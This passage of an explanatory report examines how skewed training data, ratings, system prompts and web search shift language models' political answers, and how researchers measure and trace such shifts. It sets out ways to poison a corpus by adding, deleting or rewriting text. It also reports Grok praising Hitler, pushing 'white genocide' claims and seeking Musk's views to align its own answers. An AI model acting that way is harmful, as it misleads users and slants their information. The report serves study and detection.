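# Shifting a language model's views by skewing its training data

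## Where a language model's views come from

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. People ask them about contested subjects such as taxes, immigration and wars. The answers depend a good deal on the text the developer used to train the model, and on the ratings that people or other programs later gave its replies. Anyone who can choose, write or alter some of that material may be able to change the answers.

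On 20 June 2025, according to Ngo (2025) in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, Elon Musk announced a plan to alter nearly all of the training data for Grok, the language model made by his company xAI. He wrote on X that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. He complained that ordinary training data contains "far too much garbage", and had already accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*). He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true. The replies included Holocaust denial, according to Axios in *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*.

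Musk presents this as error correction, and a corpus with fewer errors would be good to have. But the plan relies on Grok to decide what counts as an error, and Grok's decisions depend on the uncorrected text it learned from and on the people who tune it.

If xAI did all of this, how much would Grok's answers on contested questions change, if at all? Would training on slanted text damage the model's ability to reason and answer sensibly, as is often argued? And if xAI didn't disclose what it had done, could outsiders find out?

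### What became of the plan

In the months that followed, Musk described the method again on the *All-In* podcast. He said that Grok takes a Wikipedia page, a book or a website, sorts out what is true, half true, false or missing, and then rewrites it. Telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a way of cleaning up training data. One public product of such rewriting is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025. Tuquero (2025) reports that xAI had first instructed Grok to "add, modify and delete" across the top million Wikipedia articles. But a million articles are a small part of a modern training corpus, and the site's existence doesn't show that any Grok model was trained on it.

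At first, xAI disclosed very little about the models themselves. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* noted at the time that the company had named no training datasets for Grok 4, which came out within weeks of Musk's post. In late 2025, Stanford CRFM, which grades AI developers on openness, gave xAI zero on all twenty of its indicators about training data (CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* covers each one).

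In August 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) updated the summary of training content that EU law requires. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and lists publicly available internet data as the primary source. It says it also used synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, to fill gaps in fields, languages and tasks where real data is scarce. Some of this text came from the earlier Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI doesn't mention a rewritten corpus, and it left blank the optional box for other remarks on data processing.

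The "yes" under synthetic data doesn't support or undermine the story, since Maynard's table of several developers' summaries shows that Meta and OpenAI gave the same answer. The form also lists public internet data as the main source. This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the story, in which Grok's rewritten text replaced the original web, because a web page that Grok had corrected might still be listed as public internet data.

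Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). By then Musk was talking about a different source of data for it, SpaceX's engineering records from the past 25 years. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), he told SpaceX staff in August that Grok would also train on their work, which would make them the AI's "parents". He said the AI would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs, and that he thought this was good. When 凤凰网 reported the speech in *马斯克确认准备使用员工数据训练Grok AI* (2026), it was unclear which staff data the company would use, and how.

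Almost eighteen months after the announcement, there is no public evidence that Musk's company carried out the plan in full, but outsiders cannot rule out that it carried out part of it.

### From text to a stated position

The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists SpaceXAI's training stages in order, starting with pretraining, followed by "midtraining", supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Other developers use much the same sequence. The sequence is easiest to understand by following one question through it, such as "Should the government cut taxes?"

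Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens and never checks whether a sentence is true.

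What this does to the tax question shows up in a toy case. Imagine a corpus with 1,000 passages that take a side on tax cuts, 600 for and 400 against. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a model with nothing else to go on would favour the cut about 60% of the time. Now let someone tamper with 200 passages:

- Adding 200 new passages in favour makes it 800 out of 1,200, or 67%.
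- Deleting 200 of the passages against makes it 600 out of 800, or 75%.
- Rewriting 200 passages so that they switch from against to for makes it 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

The amount of tampering is the same each time, and yet rewriting moves the figure three times as far as adding does. (Musk's plan, with its missing information, deleted errors and rewritten pages, involves all three.)

A real model does more than tally views, because its predictions depend on context. It will predict one view of tax cuts after the opening lines of a trade-union newsletter and the other after the opening of a business editorial. After pretraining, it can reproduce almost every position in its corpus and imitate the sort of person who holds it, but it doesn't yet have a position of its own in any useful sense. If the prompt is only a question about tax cuts, the model may well continue with a second question,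 as though the text were a survey form.

Midtraining uses the same prediction task as pretraining, but on a smaller body of text chosen by the developer, in xAI's words "to improve specific knowledge and capabilities" (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). Someone who has a finished model can do something similar by training it on more raw text, which researchers call continued pretraining. Either way, a batch of economics essays all from one camp would enter late in training, alongside far less other text than in pretraining.

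Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write questions with good replies, and the model being trained learns to predict the replies. The set of examples is tiny next to the pretraining corpus, and much of what the model learns from it is what kind of speaker to imitate. If the examples on gun control and abortion lay out both sides without choosing one, the model will probably treat the tax question the same way, even if no example mentioned taxes. If the examples argue for one party, the model may learn to do that instead.

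The last stage is preference learning. The model produces two answers to the tax question, A in favour of the cut and B against it, and a rater picks the better one. A common method converts many such choices into a score *r* for each answer, fitted so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters pick A over B three times out of four, the gap between the two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, is ln 3, or about 1.1. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty, whose strength is usually written β, keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. At the optimum, the new odds of A over B equal the old odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the model initially gives A and B equally often, then with β at 1 it ends up giving A 75% of the time, the same rate at which raters pick it. With β at 0.5 it gives A 90% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.9%.

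Actual training runs stop short of this optimum, and no rater sees only two answers, but the formula still explains how a moderate majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model's answers. The rater can also be software, often another language model, that produces "synthetic reward signals". If that model leans one way on taxes, its scores can lean the same way.

### What "views" means

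After this training, the model gives a coherent answer when asked the question on its own. The answer might be that economists disagree, or it might be yes. This is the model's stated position, meaning the answer it gives when someone asks it about a contested question. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything in the way a person does.

In July 2025, xAI admitted to a problem with Grok 4 in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. It is hard to say what "belief" would refer to in that exchange, so the word calls for caution. Researchers can still measure the model's answers by asking the same question a thousand times, varying the wording, counting the replies, and repeating the test on a control,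 an otherwise identical model trained without the suspect data.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a large count of this kind, made around Sweden's 2026 election. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 political issues, such as whether to reduce taxes, and sorted just over 148,000 texts into positive, negative and neutral. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This finding describes Grok's output and doesn't identify the cause. Grok's corpus, example answers, raters and standing instructions could each produce such a pattern.

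Search results could also shape the views a model expresses. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, and told them not to hedge. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). (OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.) Grok searched the web during the test, and a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. When the researchers cut off web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, as Begeek reported in *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

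The test shows that a 92% figure alone can't be read as a measure of the training data, but it doesn't establish that Grok's lean came entirely from its searches. A model may refuse because it knows nothing about the candidates for some House seat, and training may well have shaped which sources it looks for and trusts.

Developers can also change a model's answers without training it, by editing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before every conversation. In February 2025, an xAI employee used it to steer Grok away from sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder, the company admitted this, called the edit unauthorised and undid it. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company again blamed an unauthorised change. Such interventions are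 crude, and users noticed the second one quickly. Researchers told Axios that there are more sophisticated ways to inject preferences, which could be more pervasive and harder to detect.

### Kinds of skew, and who can apply them

Skewed data is text or ratings that someone has chosen, written or altered so that it favours one side of a question. On the tax question, the simplest kind is a false claim, such as an article reporting that a tax cut doubled revenue when revenue fell. Selection alone can also skew data, as when every article is accurate but all of them come from writers who favour the cut. Musk's call for "divisive facts" would work this way even if each fact were accurate, since someone is choosing which facts to collect.

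A fact-checker would catch a false claim in the training data but may well miss omissions, slanted tone and biased ratings. If studies of tax cuts and deficits are missing from the corpus, the remaining text may be true and even-tempered, and someone who reads it line by line will find nothing wrong. Tone can skew the data through word choice, since "tax relief" and "a handout to the rich" can describe the same bill. Biased ratings leave the text unchanged but reward one answer over another.

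Axios describes three ways a developer can shift a model's views: changing the training data, rewarding the desired answers in post-training, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and can pick up an ideological slant. Rumman Chowdhury, a former Twitter researcher, told the outlet that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try. A developer can also skew a corpus without meaning to. SpaceXAI, like its competitors, filters its data for quality, and a filter that happened to give lower scores to one camp's way of writing would leave out some of that camp's text.

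A customer who fine-tunes a model gets it after the developer has trained it, so the customer can't change the original corpus. They can add example answers or ratings, or more raw text if the model's weights are available to download. A small organisation could produce a few thousand slanted answers on taxes. The fine-tuning affects only the customer's own copy and the people who use it.

Strangers who post on the web could get their text into a model that millions of people use, but they can't delete the other side's articles. They also have no say in whether a crawler (the program that collects web pages) picks up their text or a filter removes it. Grok's training data is fairly open to outsiders. SpaceXAI crawled the web for training data from January 2024 to June 2026, includes posts from X, and may also train on users' conversations with Grok unless they opt out.

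A state that controls its media can add text to the training data on a scale no individual could match. It can also remove text through censorship, at least within its own borders and often across most of what exists in its language. It can do this without having language models in mind. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, which began publication in 1926, was meant to show the superiority of socialist culture. Prospect traces Ruwiki, a pro-Russian offshoot of Wikipedia, back to it through the Great Russian Encyclopedia, which Ruwiki uses as source material. The magazine adds that virtually all large language models rely on Wikipedia, so a slanted work in the same format and style is at least a plausible route for those views into training data. A government can also commission its own model, which gives it all of a developer's options.

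## How stated positions are measured and traced to training

To find out whether skewed data has shifted a model's answers, researchers need to score those answers before and after the training. They also need some evidence that the training caused the difference, because the model's instructions and web searches can shift its answers too.

### Four ways of asking

The simplest method works like an opinion poll. A researcher asks the model a question such as "Should the government cut taxes?", offers fixed options such as yes, no and not sure, and counts the replies. When the question comes from a real survey, the researcher can also compare the model's answers with the public's. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The quiz places the respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian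 to authoritarian (*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, 2025).

Open questions are closer to how people use chatbots, but someone has to decide which way the answers lean. The model might write a few paragraphs about tax cuts, for example. When there are thousands of answers, another language model, known as a judge, usually labels or scores them according to written instructions.

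In a forced-choice test, the researcher asks the model to choose between two answers, such as the Democrat or the Republican, and tells it not to hedge. This can reveal a preference that a summary of both sides would hide, but it can also exaggerate one, since a model that leans only slightly towards one side may name that side every time.

The last method uses the model's probabilities and needs no answer at all. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Researchers take two opposed sentences, such as "The government should cut taxes" and "The government should raise taxes", and compute

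log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

A positive result means the model gives the sentence with "cut" a higher probability than the one with "raise". If the model gives "cut" a probability of 4% and "raise" 1%, and the rest of the two sentences is equally likely, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4.

This method works on models fresh from pretraining, which often don't answer questions, and it can detect changes too small to alter a reply. But in the example, 95% of the probability is on other words, so the model might say neither sentence. "Cut taxes" may also get a higher probability just because it is the more common phrase. Developers of closed models often don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

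### The lean score and the shift

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, wanted to know how far training on partisan answers moves a model. They asked open questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 label each answer left, neutral or right. A left answer counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a right one as +1. The average is the lean score:

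S = (number of right answers − number of left answers) / number of all answers.

It runs from −1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right. The shift is the score after the skewed training minus the score without it:

shift = S(after) − S(before).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the judge labels 60 answers left, 30 neutral and 10 right. The lean score is (10 − 60)/100 = −0.5. After training on skewed data, the model gives 20 left, 30 neutral and 50 right answers to the same questions, for a score of (50 − 20)/100 = +0.3. The shift is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8, out of a possible 2.

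Some of that could be luck, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The variance of a single label is the share of answers that aren't neutral, minus S². That makes 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 before the training and 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61 after it. The standard error of the shift is then √((0.45 + 0.61)/100), or about 0.10, which puts the true shift somewhere between 0.6 and 1.0 with 95% confidence. With ten questions instead of a hundred, the range would be roughly 0.2 to 1.4. (Both ranges assume that the answers are independent. If the hundred questions are really five questions reworded twenty times, the uncertainty is larger.)

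Chen and colleagues computed a separate score for each of six topics because opposing positions can cancel out in an average. A model that is firmly left on guns and firmly right on immigration would average 0, the same score as a model that never takes sides.

A model's starting point also limits how far it can shift in each direction. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), a model at −0.5 can move 1.5 to the right but only 0.5 to the left. All four of the unaltered models that Chen and colleagues tested leaned left to some degree, so equally strong training in each direction could produce a larger shift to the right for this reason alone.

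The measured shift also depends on which model serves as the baseline. Chen and colleagues subtracted the score of the model before fine-tuning, so their shift includes any effects of fine-tuning that don't depend on the data's political slant, such as making the model more willing to give opinions. They partly control for this because they trained some copies on left-leaning answers and others on right-leaning ones. If fine-tuning itself pushed the answers one way, both sets of copies would move that way, and the gap between them would still show the effect of the slant.

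### What can distort the numbers

Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Suppose a model agrees 70% of the time that the government should cut taxes, which looks like clear support. If it also agrees 60% of the time that the government should *not* cut taxes, it favours the cut in only 40% of its replies to the reversed statement. Across both wordings it favours the cut 55% of the time on average, so most of the apparent lean came from its tendency to agree.

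Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found other sources of instability in the Political Compass Test. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to pick one of the quiz's options. Without that requirement, the models gave substantively different answers, and their answers changed again when they could reply in open text. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced a choice and how they paraphrased a statement. Real users seldom ask chatbots survey questions, so a result that appears only under the quiz's rules may be weak evidence of what those users read.

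One response has been to keep using the quiz, as *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* does. The paper concedes that fixed options miss much of what a model would say freely, but argues that they give a consistent basis for comparing many models. It also cites a 2024 study by David Rozado, which found that the direction of the models' lean stayed the same across different questionnaires. These are reasonable arguments for using the quiz to measure a shift, because both versions of the model answer under the same rules and some of the distortion should cancel out. They give much weaker support to a claim about where a single model stands.

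*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) instead measures the instability. It covers two families of open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and samples 300 configurations of the quiz for each combination of model version and assigned political role. The configurations span 14 languages and also differ in phrasing, the format of the answer key and other factors. The study then calculates how much of the variation in scores comes from each factor.

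Averaging over many wordings makes a small shift easier to distinguish from noise. If, for example, rewording alone moved a model's score by about 0.2 in either direction, a shift of 0.1 on a single wording could easily be an accident. Averaging over 300 independent wordings would reduce the noise to 0.2/√300, or about 0.01, and a shift of 0.1 would be hard to attribute to wording.

Other researchers, including Chen and colleagues, use open answers, so the judge's bias can affect their results. A judge that leans left may label a right-wing argument as slanted and its left-wing counterpart as common sense. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after training, their effect on the measured shift is limited. In the worked example, a judge that mislabels a tenth of the neutral answers as left would turn −0.5 into −0.53 and +0.3 into +0.27. The shift would still be 0.8, but only because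 both rounds had 30 neutral answers. If training changes the number of neutral answers, the size of the judge's error also changes.

Chen and colleagues chose GPT-4 to grade their models' answers because it had written most of the answers in their dataset and because ordinary crowdworkers often lack the knowledge to recognise political ideology in a text. Its labels agreed closely with those of three human annotators and two other models. But GPT-4 had also written the slanted training answers, so the trained models might have picked up partisan turns of phrase that GPT-4 recognises and other judges wouldn't. Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves and ran the Political Compass Test on their trained models as a second measure. Röttger and colleagues showed that this test has faults too, but they differ from those of GPT-4's grading, so agreement between the two measures would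 be stronger evidence than either result alone.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that models' political neutrality also varies with the language of the question. The study's judge received its instructions in English but graded replies written in other languages, so a measured difference between two languages could partly reflect how well the judge reads them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

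OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of the company's own models using about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics. OpenAI worded the questions on each topic with slants ranging from liberal to neutral to conservative, to see when bias appears and what form it takes. An automated grader then scored the answers on five kinds of bias.

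According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-5 mostly stayed neutral when the prompt was balanced or only slightly partisan. Moderate bias appeared mainly with emotionally charged prompts, when the model might give a personal opinion, present one side of the issue or amplify the user's rhetoric. Strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference seemed smaller in GPT-5 than in the older GPT-4o and o3.

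Anthropic's test pairs a request to argue for a policy with a request to argue against it. According to *Clash of Languages*, which reuses the method, a judge model sees both replies together and picks one of three verdicts on whether the model treated the sides evenly. The judge then grades each reply separately for compliance, on a five-level scale, and for hedging (opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty and caveats).

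*Clash of Languages* subtracts the "pro" score from the "con" score to measure the gap between them. If a model's essay for tax cuts scores 2 for hedging and its essay against them scores 4, the gap is +2, which means the model weakened the case against tax cuts with more caveats.

Anthropic used its own Claude models as judges, and they might favour Claude's way of writing. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a subsample of 250 prompts. The two judges differed most over Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's staff reviewed the cases by hand and found that GPT-5 had sometimes called a pair of replies even-handed although one of them, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user asked. So the judges applied different standards, and a model's score depended partly on which standard the tester preferred.

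*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) looks for bias in tone by pairing subjects with similar roles on opposite political sides, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. It asks the model to write for and against each one. One measure compares the rhetoric and framing of the replies, and the other compares how much real help they give. This can catch a model that agrees to praise both presidents but praises one warmly and the other grudgingly.

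None of these tests measures which way a model leans politically. A model that argues equally well for and against tax cuts would pass Anthropic's test even if it always said yes when users asked whether tax cuts were a good idea. To detect skewed training, a tester needs to ask such questions directly as well as compare paired essays.

### Training, instructions or search

The system prompt, web searches, notes about the user and filters for sensitive topics can all change a chatbot's answer while the model's weights stay the same. To separate the causes, a tester changes one and keeps the others fixed.

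In late October 2026, AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, would not tell some American users who had won the 2020 presidential election and referred them to the Federal Election Commission's reports. Google's Gemini app answered that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) reports that journalists who reached AI Mode from other countries also got a direct answer, and that one in Britain got it until she set her connection to appear American. Changing a connection's apparent location doesn't retrain a model, so the cause was almost certainly in the software around it. *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google said its systems check election answers against outside sources and that it was fixing the problem. Molloy objects that nobody outside Google can verify this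 explanation.

ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations has a smaller effect. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 American users in the last days before the midterms. Each asked the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being shown the memory setting.

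Asking twice with memory off showed how much the answers vary by chance. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than this chance variation, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but a tester using a personal account could mistake it for a slant in the model.

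### The Convovo election test

The Convovo study of October 2026, in which Grok mostly chose Republicans and GPT mostly chose Democrats, is harder to interpret. The researchers gave the models only the name of each race, not a list of candidates. They asked each model about 479 congressional and governors' races three times each, for 1,437 answers per model. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) analyzes the data that Convovo published. The table uses those counts and adds lean scores, which count a Democratic answer as −1, a Republican answer as +1 and any other answer as 0.

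| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Named the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Lean score, all answers | −0.73 | +0.60 |
| Lean score, two main parties only | −0.95 | +0.83 |

The widely reported figures of 97% and 92% are shares of only the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. Across all answers, GPT named the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok named the Republican 66% of the time. The models still lean strongly in opposite directions, but they refused about a quarter of the time even when told not to.

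Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 cases in heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 cases in heavily Democratic ones. The models' choices therefore didn't simply follow the local favourite.

Convovo then turned off web search for 30 races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined to choose in the other five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, concluded that GPT's choice is already largely in its weights, while Grok's depends mostly on its search terms and sources (Begeek quotes him in French).

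The conclusion about GPT is well supported, at least for forced choices. Grok's position is less clear, because a refusal hides any preference the model might have. Three Democrats out of three is too small a sample to show a lean in the other direction, since a fair coin would give that result one time in eight.

Convovo also tested whether Grok declined because it didn't know who was running. For this test, Convovo turned off search for all 479 races and supplied the candidates' names and parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. So not knowing who was running doesn't explain Grok's refusals, though Grok may have known little about what the candidates stood for.

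Hidden instructions are another possible explanation. Convovo added no system prompt, yet every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. If these were instructions, they may have told Grok to avoid recommending candidates or to search in a particular way. In that case, even with search turned off, the test would measure the trained model together with those instructions.

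Training may have shaped the searches too. Begeek reports that Grok more often searched for information on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, and GPT on health care and abortion. Commercial arrangements may also matter. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that GPT relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI.

Swapping the models' sources would help to separate these influences. The researchers could save the pages each model found, give GPT's pages to Grok and Grok's to GPT, and ask again with search turned off. If the choices changed with the pages, the sources would be the main influence. If each model still chose its usual party, the slant would come from its training or its hidden instructions.

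Whether a model answers can also depend on the interface. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the question that the developer versions answered, though Parikh says simple prompts drew similar recommendations from the apps.

### What a search brings in

Live elections are a poor subject for measuring the effects of training. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training stops well before polling day, so current facts about a race have to come from the web. They traced what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 Senate races. Grok often read the *New York Times* in their study, but in Convovo's test it often cited a Christian conservative voter guide. The two studies asked different questions, and one model's sources may vary a good deal with the question.

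In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, audited the sources chatbots cite. Its analysts chose 12 partisan websites that pose as local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right, and asked seven chatbots questions based on those sites' recent coverage. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan, according to the Politico article quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

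ChatGPT cited such sites most often, in 17 of 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). Copilot, at 13 of 24 (54.2%), cited them in only one more answer than Claude (50%). NewsGuard built its questions around these sites' own stories, so the 48.2% figure doesn't estimate how often chatbots cite them on election questions in general. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) adds that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources.

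The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts thought the progressive sites' much higher publishing rate was a more likely reason for the gap than a learned preference for the left.

How a company selects search results can also matter. In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up imitation local-news sites aimed at key House races, while Google's products did not promote them.

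### Grok's incidents in 2025

xAI's explanations of Grok's best-known failures in 2025 nearly all concern instructions and search. The company blamed the February and May incidents on unauthorised edits to the system prompt. After the second, the "white genocide" replies, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders run a model with and without a given line and compare the answers.

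On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and said that an update to the code around the bot, separate from the underlying language model, had restored old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to be blunt, not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said they had caused Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

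The timing fits this explanation. The behaviour began suddenly and stopped once the company removed the instructions, whereas a slant in the weights would normally last until the company replaced or retrained the model. Still, xAI was explaining its own failure, and a faulty update is less embarrassing than a model with extremist training. The explanation also doesn't rule out a role for training, because an instruction to be blunt leads to praise of Hitler only if the model has learned to produce such text and to associate it with blunt speakers. Running the same instructions on several companies' models would show how much of the behaviour was specific to Grok.

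Within about a week of the earlier incident, which xAI attributed to Grok's instructions, users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname and it answered "MechaHitler". xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the incident. In the same July statement, xAI admitted that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions. It changed the prompts to address both problems.

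### From the weights back to the data

Even a test with no search, memory or hidden instructions shows only that the slant is in the weights, not which part of training put it there. GPT's choice of Democrats in 24 of 30 races could come from its pretraining text, or from the example answers or ratings used in later training.

A developer can narrow down where a lean came from by putting the same questions to copies of the model saved before and after each training stage. If the lean score is near 0 after training on example answers and −0.6 after preference learning, the ratings used in preference learning are the first thing to check. Outsiders can do the same only if the developer releases those copies.

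Otherwise they have to build their own control by training two copies of a model, one with the suspect text added to its training data and the other with neutral text of the same length. If the copies' lean scores differ by more than chance would produce, the suspect text caused the difference.

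## State media in the pretraining data

When a government controls its country's press, it also affects the text that developers collect from the web in that country's language. Waight, Yang and colleagues concluded from six studies that this already changes the answers of commercial models made in the United States. *Nature* published the studies in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. Five of them are about China, including a training experiment that the researchers, as outsiders, had to run themselves.

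*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, adds that governments may have this influence without intending it.

### State text in an open corpus

The first study looked for Chinese state text in a publicly searchable corpus. The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had linked to central government scripts. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved content.

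They compared both collections with the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. For each pair of documents they measured how many five-word sequences the two had in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in first document × sequences in second document).

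The researchers counted two documents as a match if they scored at least 0.2, which is the score for two documents of 500 sequences each that share 100. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

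The project's companion website describes 1.64% as roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison counts copied text for the state and web addresses for Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is fairer and still large.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often because official wording had spread across the Chinese web. A developer who blocked the state's own sites would therefore leave most of this text in the corpus. However, a match doesn't prove that a page favours the government, since a critical report may quote an official text at length.

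### The phrase-completion test

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study had to test for state text indirectly. A model can sometimes recite a passage that appeared many times in its training data. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. One phrase combines the party slogans "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds". They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, set it to produce the most probable continuation, and compared the result with the real ending.

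To allow for small differences such as punctuation, they used the edit distance, which is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided it by the length of the longer text and counted a text as memorised if the result was below 0.4.

Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for about 1,000 phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. The web phrases were a demanding benchmark because some were notices that websites repeat very often, such as that reprinting an article doesn't imply agreement with it.

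The researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to have memorised, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that a tenth of the training data came from the state. A low rate wouldn't show that the text was absent either, because models can reproduce very little of their training data, about 1% in one estimate for an older model.

The more serious objection is that a model might guess the ending of a stock phrase it had never seen. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the common web phrases, which makes guessing a less likely explanation. They also tried 30-word phrases and found a similar pattern in every model but GPT-3.5. Then they tested the models on random three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the models completed 37 different passages closely enough to count, and Claude Opus completed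 26 of them.

Some of those passages are stronger evidence than others. Four models continued a report of Xi Jinping's condolences after a passenger plane caught fire at a Moscow airport, but such messages follow a formula, so the models could have guessed the wording. Three models continued a 2015 report of an interest-rate cut with the correct new rates, 5.1% and 2.25%. They could hardly have guessed those figures, though they could have learned them from another account of the same decision. Together, the results make it very likely that the models trained on a good deal of state-written text. The test can't identify the website a model got the text from, or show that the text changed the model's answers.

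### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta released for download. Its pretraining data contained very little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state media, so it was close to a clean starting point.

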